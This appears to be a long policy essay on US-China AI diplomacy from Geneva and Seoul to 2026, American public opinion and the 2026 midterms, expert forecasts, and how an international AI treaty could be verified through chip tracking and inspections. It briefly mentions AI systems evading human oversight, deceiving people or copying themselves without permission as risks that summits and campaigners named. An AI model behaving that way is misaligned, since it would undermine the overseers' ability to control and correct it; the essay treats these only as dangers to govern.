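One common explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people, but their choices probably reflected what each had come for. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame a mismatch between political and technical officials. But China's delegation included officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator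 too, so China could have sent more specialists if it had wanted a technical discussion.

A second explanation is that China had not yet recognised the danger. Sullivan thought Chinese officials cared more about spreading AI through their economy than about AGI, so talk of losing control seemed irrelevant to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He says Chinese researchers follow American work closely and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different goal. Both may be right, since a country's researchers can understand a risk years before its diplomats do.

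The chip controls made either problem worse. A country trying to keep its rival behind will struggle to persuade it that a proposed limit is for everyone's safety. Stalin's government had similarly concluded that the Baruch Plan was meant to keep the Soviet Union behind. The obvious bargain was to ease the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The United States rejected it in 2024, and Carnegie thinks it should reject it again.

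### Seoul and Lima

A week after the Geneva talks, South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China signed neither.

The ministers' statement was more specific than anything from Bletchley. It named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance when a system deceives people or copies itself without permission. Thresholds for severe risk could have become the basis of a conditional commitment, but the ministers promised only to develop proposals for them, which they hoped to have ready before the next summit,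 in France.

Companies promised more. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that broke them risked embarrassment but no penalty.

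In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and also provided for safety testing. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said in a speech that day that AI was advancing faster than other technologies had (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024).

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement together before.

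The American text of the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets without contradicting it. The statement has no definitions or verification measures. Neither president gave up much by agreeing to it, because neither wanted to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. China had declined to sign a broader American declaration on military AI that more than fifty governments supported, according to China-US Focus.

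At Lima, a year after Woodside, the two governments did at least agree on something about AI. Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found them uninterested. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after the Geneva meeting.

### From safety to competition

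Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

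The Paris statement was not binding, so the two refusals to sign it did not weaken any limit on AI. Its lack of thresholds for severe risk was a more serious failure, as ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit. Several of the sixteen companies also missed their deadline for publishing safety frameworks.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. In it, the administration told agencies to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, sell American AI to allies and oppose Chinese influence in international bodies. It also asked the government to test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration therefore still recognised the dangers, but treated them as a domestic matter while the country competed internationally.

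Its policy on chips was less consistent. Biden had extended the controls in 2023 and 2024, and in his last week in office he issued a rule that would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. Trump's officials withdrew that rule in May 2025. They blocked and then again allowed sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Officials who supported such sales argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to build an industry of their own.

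Three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In an accompanying action plan, China called for common standards, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. It had said in 2023 that AI must remain under human control, but its new proposals would not have limited what Chinese laboratories could build. In August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty members and an annual dialogue on AI, neither of which can impose rules. The following February, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

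People outside government asked for much more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human approval. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but no government adopted either this proposal or the red lines.

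The fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, met in New Delhi in February 2026. India wanted to discuss access to AI and its use in development more than its dangers. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. That was roughly three times as many as at Bletchley, but the declaration was voluntary, and none of the earlier summit texts had placed an enforceable duty on signatories either. Kratsios had also repeated in New Delhi that the US government rejected global governance of AI.

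### What governments enforced and paid for

Domestic measures give a better idea of what each government thought important, because somebody had to comply with them or pay for them.

| Measure | Main concern | What it required | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Advantage over China | Licences to sell China advanced chips and the equipment to make them | In force, with some sales allowed |
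| Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Content and social stability | Security assessments for influential public services, and no forbidden content | In force |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Misuse and severe risks | Reports on the largest training runs and on safety tests | Revoked |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Severe risks | Nothing, since companies submitted their models voluntarily | Renamed the AI Security Institute |
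| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Harm to the public, including severe risks | Assessment and reduction of severe risks by developers of the most capable models | Duties in force for new models since August 2025 |

The European law is the strongest evidence that a major government recognised a danger as well as an advantage. It covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, including the leading American developers. But Europe has few leading developers of its own, so it had less to lose by regulating them. The United States had more at stake, and it kept its controls on China longer than its reporting requirements for American companies.

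Spending was just as uneven. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, which Sullivan pointed out was more than the Manhattan Project cost in real terms. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI safety institute. China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry in the same month as the Geneva talks. These sums exaggerate the difference in priorities, because factories cost far more than teams of testers and chips have many uses besides AI. They still suggest that both governments expected AI to matter mainly as a source of power and wealth.

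Even that recognition may have been shallow. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superintelligence. It reports a policy adviser's view, in June 2025, that most members of Congress did not believe AI companies' claims to be building superintelligence. It adds that politicians expect engineers to solve the safety problem, while people in the industry expect regulators to. The supplement quotes no officials, and these are campaigners' impressions, but the sale of H200 chips is easier to understand if officials were thinking about market share and better chatbots.

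### Does alerting governments prevent a race or start one?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the American government to be alarmed about advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress within about a year. He wrote that the resulting superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expected China to recognise this and try to steal the technology or catch up. He wanted the American government to secure the laboratories and eventually run a national project.

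He also argued that a large lead would make development safer, because a country two years ahead could pause for some months if its systems proved hard to control, while one only two months ahead could not. He distrusted an early treaty between equals because either side might break out of it and win within months. He thought the United States should first build a commanding lead with its allies, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for not competing. Soviet negotiators refused a similar sequence in 1946, and he gives little reason to think that Beijing would find it more attractive.

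Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted much of this account of the stakes but opposed a Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that if the United States tried to build a system that could dominate China, China would spy on the project, then disrupt training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort might bomb the data centres. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Since each could sabotage the other's attempt, neither could expect to win by racing. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

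Aschenbrenner sees a China alert to AI's significance as a stronger competitor. Hendrycks and his co-authors think China's alertness also restrains the United States, without the need for a treaty. They do want the two countries to make this restraint safer, for example by explaining in advance what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities.

The scheme depends on each government judging correctly how close the other is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in separate chapters. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A false report that a rival was about to succeed could therefore lead to a real attack. Victims may also struggle to identify who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes it harder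 to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions as Aschenbrenner and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if China does not understand what superintelligence could do, the United States has no Chinese project to beat, and if China does understand, an American project invites theft or attack. China could keep pace by spying, and if American security prevented that, China would have more reason to use force. If the project survived, its developers would still have to control the superintelligence. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower American democracy as easily as they could a foreign army.

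They conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so they think imperfect inspections would be enough. But a government that doubts the danger would value mutual restraint less, and might still face a prisoner's dilemma.

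So the argument works only for a government that believes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that building it might be disastrous. A government can easily believe the first and doubt the second. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers saw a winner-takes-all race and that almost none supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

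James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, questions the first half. He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or create a perfect defence, partly because nobody could test such a plan realistically. The rival could also use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to race or to attack a rival's laboratories. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger Washington and Beijing share.

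Kreps blames uncertainty for most of the danger. She expects a long "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so each assumes the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other through repeated crises. Faster development would shorten the period, provided governments could observe one another's progress through published tests and by tracking computing power and data centres' energy use. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

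Kreps's history fits the argument poorly. The atomic bomb existed throughout those years, and both countries had it by the time of the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. Its arrival did not end the uncertainty, which was largely about what each side would dare to do. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If the dangerous period will be short anyway, the case for hurrying through it is weaker. Her case for openness is stronger, but openness would help at any speed. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

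Brundage replies that haste is itself dangerous. Companies that once held back new models for months now give outside testers days or weeks, which he attributes partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave governments little time to learn from mistakes.

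Events up to early 2026 do not settle whether alarm about AI causes races. Warnings about extinction came after the chip controls, so they cannot have caused them, and the warnings helped to bring about the Bletchley summit and the talks that Biden and Xi agreed to at Woodside. On the other side, the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Katzke and Futerman noted soon afterwards that this idea had not yet had much influence on policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China.

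The dispute is about what governments would do if they believed superintelligence was near and decisive. The United States was selling powerful chips to its main rival, and China was concentrating on factories, robots and other applications. Neither government seems to have acted on that belief before spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

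## What publics and experts have believed, 2022 to 2026

American voters did little to make their government act sooner, although about half of them have been more worried than hopeful about AI since 2023. Pollsters measure awareness (whether people have heard of AI), concern (whether it worries them), and salience (how high it ranks among the issues that decide their votes). Salience matters most for whether a government changes its policy, because politicians can ignore a widespread worry for years if it doesn't lose them votes.

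### Awareness and concern

A Pew survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 found that 95% had heard at least a little about AI, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. A year later, Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about several subjects. For AI, 48% answered "a lot", compared with 36% for the cost of health care. The voter sample was not random, so the comparison is more useful than either percentage alone.

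Pew also asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The national figures below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and those for people under 30 from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 |
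|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Pew ran the December 2022 survey less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern had risen by 14 points by the next one. Pew described AI differently in 2021, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the later ones, which all use the same wording. The national figure has been steady since 2023, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

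Much of this worry is about work. In June 2026, 71% of Pew's 3,488 respondents thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers feared technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Many people apparently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without eliminating their own.

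In April 2026 Chapman University's annual survey of 1,221 American adults found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, and 49.7% of it harming the economy. These fears ranked third and seventh, while government corruption ranked first at 61.1%, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI had never been in the top ten before, but the researchers had not previously asked about it specifically, so its appearance there is weak evidence that the fear is growing.

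None of these results shows how many people fear losing control of AI. Someone who tells Pew they are "more concerned" could be thinking of unemployment, fake videos or human extinction.

### Support for limits

An Ipsos poll reported by Tokenfeed found that over 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted development to slow down. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, judges public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that there is little data for most countries. Pew compared the United States with 24 other countries and found less concern about AI in many of them (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). A treaty would also need China's consent, and American polls don't measure opinion there.

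People who want AI to slow down may not accept an enforceable treaty with a rival, and American polls on the atomic bomb showed a similar gap in 1945. Mentioning China in a poll question could raise support by reassuring people that American companies would not be the only ones to stop, or lower it by reminding them that China could cheat. Polls about slowing AI in general are therefore a poor guide to how voters would judge an actual agreement with China that allowed inspectors into American data centres.

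### The midterm elections of November 2026

AI was a minor political issue in the United States at the start of the 2026 election year. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked Americans an open question about the problems they wanted tackled in 2026. Immigration came first with 44%, and AI did not make the top ten, where the lowest entry had 13% (*The Public's Priorities and Expectations*, 2025). In March 2026, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group still expected AI to be "background music" that made people more anxious about the economy (GZERO Media, *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). A Republican pollster who worked on an NBC survey that month called the issue "up for grabs" between the parties (report reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026).

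Data centres gave people something nearby to oppose. Rising electricity bills had already influenced elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia in November 2025, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). In Georgia, where the main power company had raised bills six times in two years, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates it. By May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. (The 48% is a share of all Americans.)

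On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly.

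Polls give mixed evidence on whether AI decided votes for Congress. In an NBC poll in October, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters treated them as a major factor, though not the most crucial one.

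These results are compatible, because people who can name only one issue tend to choose the economy or the cost of living, whereas people asked directly about data centres can call them a major factor without ranking them against other issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that voters' main objection to data centres is that they might raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about them is recorded as concern about the cost of living. Data centres therefore mattered more than the low figures suggest, but probably less than the high ones do.

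Opponents of data centres leaned towards the Democrats, who won control of Congress. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. A single survey cannot show whether people opposed data centres before they decided to vote Democratic, and some Democrats may have adopted their candidates' view.

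The campaigns give mixed evidence. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres and beat the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development before he announced a halt to new permits. But Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that this was because the issue no longer distinguished them from Republicans, many of whom had also turned against data centres. Leading the Future, a political network funded by Silicon Valley investors, had announced about $100 million in backing, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

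When respondents were asked in August to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% higher bills. Another 13% distrusted AI or the industry generally, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Campaign advisers heard more about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn skills that AI would make worthless. Protecting children and preventing catastrophe seem to have mattered much less to voters.

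Voters in dozens of towns and counties recognised that AI mattered, if the test is whether a law changed. They were mostly protecting their water, bills and neighbourhoods. Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to focus on fairly trivial dangers. A much higher electricity bill isn't trivial to the person paying it, but he was right that the first big public revolt would have little to do with losing control of AI.

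### How attention becomes policy

Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle" (1972) is one of several explanations political scientists have for why worry leads to new policy at some times and not at others. People discover a problem with alarm, believe for a while that they can solve it, find out what a solution would require, and lose interest as another problem takes its place. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's main problem in the month after the attacks of September 2001, but fewer than 1% did in August 2026. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created during the excitement usually outlast it.

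Concern about AI has not followed this cycle so far, since the share of Americans who are concerned has stayed near half for three years. But Downs was describing attention rather than concern, and AI ranked so low among voters' priorities that it had little room to fall. Concern can also last a long time without becoming urgent. Climate change came last of eleven issues in an October 2026 Gallup poll of 1,057 registered voters, with 29% calling it extremely important to their vote (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). The economy, health care and the war in Iran ranked highest, as Saad (2026) also reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

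A shock can make an issue a higher priority. Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn about at the same time. Officials have no chance to prepare their account, so groups that want change can get a hearing that defenders of existing policy would normally deny them. The effect depends heavily on whether such a group exists and is ready to use the event.

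Even strong demand for action may produce nothing. John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and that policy changes when somebody connects all three during a short "policy window". Opponents of data centres had a visible problem in the buildings themselves, a simple solution in the moratorium, and candidates from both parties who wanted their votes. The danger of uncontrolled AI is harder to picture, and voters have not heard of any draft treaty to address it.

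### What forecasters expected

Whether the public is late also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need.

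The medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row is calculated from these medians, assuming steady growth from the 1.5 hours METR had recorded when the survey opened to eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
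| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubling time implied by the first row | 21 months | 11 months | 4.6 years |

On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly matched the other two. If the experts' date of 2030 is right, progress from that point will have to slow until task length doubles only about every three years.

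Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and cites earlier research that found the same on three other tests.

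There are good reasons to doubt the fastest forecasts. The 33% score on the programming test represents only five of fifteen problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Software is also easier to practise on and mark automatically than most office work, so success there may not carry over to other jobs. Some forecasters attribute the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble, and progress might slow if investors stopped paying for them. Answers also depend on how a question is worded, as they did in the survey Yudkowsky cited.

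The same panel expects AI to reach general competence much later than it expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks. General competence here means outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. Tools that fall short of this definition could still transform weapons or AI research, though a government could take these figures as a reason to wait.

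The public's beliefs are also changing more slowly. The institute asked participants to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Most of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so other people may be paying even less attention.

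Experts expect more from AI than the public does and fear it less. In 2024, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, according to The Next Web (2026). In the institute's 2026 survey, the figures were 57.5% and 42%. The questions and samples differed, so the public has not necessarily become more hopeful. A government that adopted the average expert's view would see more advantage in AI, but not necessarily more of the shared danger.

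The American public's concern about AI had reached its present level by August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. However, the issue never became a national priority, and the public expects major advances later than experts do. Voters would probably be willing to listen to a president who wanted an agreement with China, but few would have changed their vote in 2026 because a president did not want one.

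## How long an AI agreement would take, and what can be prepared

Governments that recognise the danger of advanced AI late can still reach an agreement in time if the process is short, and engineers, lawyers and diplomats can start work now to shorten it. Without preparation, it may be very long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The two countries signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994.

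The lead time for an AI agreement is the time governments need to agree on the facts, draft a text, build ways to verify compliance, ratify the signed agreement, and decide how to respond to violations.

### Facts, text and ratification

Governments already have a shared account of the science. In January 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute published the *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 33 countries. Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how soon that could happen.

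A shared test of danger is further off. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly alter a system's score, and that the British institute does not treat its own tests as proof of safety. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a system that fails a biology test probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets non-experts do the work, and then designing tests to match. If two governments settled this beforehand, they would have less to argue about in a crisis.

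The text is the easiest part of an agreement to prepare. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the earlier treaties they draw on, and leaves many technical details to annexes. But a ready text saves months only if the parties already want roughly the same thing. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy were also detailed, and they did not lead to an agreement.

Little can be done in advance to speed up ratification. The Montreal Protocol took fifteen months from signature to entry into force, and Kyoto took more than seven years. START took three, largely because the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor states had to join. A US president can avoid a Senate vote by making an agreement that is not a treaty, but the next president can leave it more easily. The United States entered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way and left in 2018.

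### How one country could check another

Engineers could save the most time by preparing verification methods in advance. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) considers how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance even if a cheating government spent billions of dollars on evasion.

The simplest method is for each country to declare its data centres and the AI chips in them. Foreign inspectors then count the chips, check a sample of serial numbers, and install cameras to show whether any are removed. This needs no new technology, but governments have to let the inspectors in.

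Inspectors also have to find chips that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart propose mainly tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which a government could disguise or split into smaller sites. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from production onwards. Older chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

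A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another computer reply in its place.

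Finally, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. Most proposals limit the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at full speed would take about 280,000 hours to reach that limit. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 96% of those hours to be sure no such run took place. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.6%.

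One way to check declared work is to repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both governments trust, although no such place exists. Another is to limit the connections between chips, because chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need an agreement soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors don't have to read any code. However, the slow connections might hamper permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could defeat the scheme.

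The table gives their estimates of the time needed to design each measure and put it into use.

| Measure | What it would show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Whether the register is accurate | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | Whether chips leave | Under 2 years |
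| Comparison of power use with that of approved work | Whether the work has changed | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor sealed in a box with an existing chip | Where the chip is and what it does | 1 to 3 years |
| Location from response times | Roughly where a chip is | 2 to 4 years |
| New chips with built-in controls | Where the chip is and what it does | 2 to 5 years |

These estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 2001. They therefore measure how long verification would take once governments had fully recognised the danger, and with less support it would take longer. Research could begin sooner, but progress seems to have been slow. A year after this survey, Scher and colleagues still described technical methods for checking chips remotely as being at an early stage.

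The quickest measures are also among the most intrusive. Inspectors could enter a rival's data centres within months, but only if the rival accepted the trade-off between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Sealed processors could reveal much less, so early research on them might make an agreement acceptable as well as quicker. A government that would never let inspectors read its code might accept a device that reports only whether the government is complying.

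### What nuclear inspections suggest

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how governments verified treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and test bans. It found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, although these systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

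Weaker inspection systems came first and sometimes failed. Nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that governments declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections, which policymakers then strengthened. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones.

Baker concludes that AI verification would be no harder than what governments managed with nuclear weapons, provided that two preparations are made. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments must set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers that they can extend quickly. The second preparation matters most if governments recognise the significance of advanced AI late, because a small inspectorate with trained staff could grow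 much faster than a new one. Nuclear inspectors, however, began work in the late 1950s, and governments gave them much stronger powers only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991.

In 2023, Baker considered training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Google has since trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and OpenAI has improved its models partly by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a limit on training would not cover. New START, a successor to START with one of the inspection systems Baker rates most highly, has also expired. Russia had stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Its reasons had little to do with the treaty, so better instruments would not have kept it in.

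Scher and colleagues suggest how a weak system for AI might grow. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The early steps also include hotlines, and the two governments announced an AI incident channel in September 2026. Both MIRI papers warn against choices that would make later inspections harder, such as building secret data centres or putting AI chips inside sensitive military bases.

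### Responding to violations

Detecting violations helps only if violators face consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, can both veto such measures, so a similar arrangement for AI could restrain smaller countries but not them.

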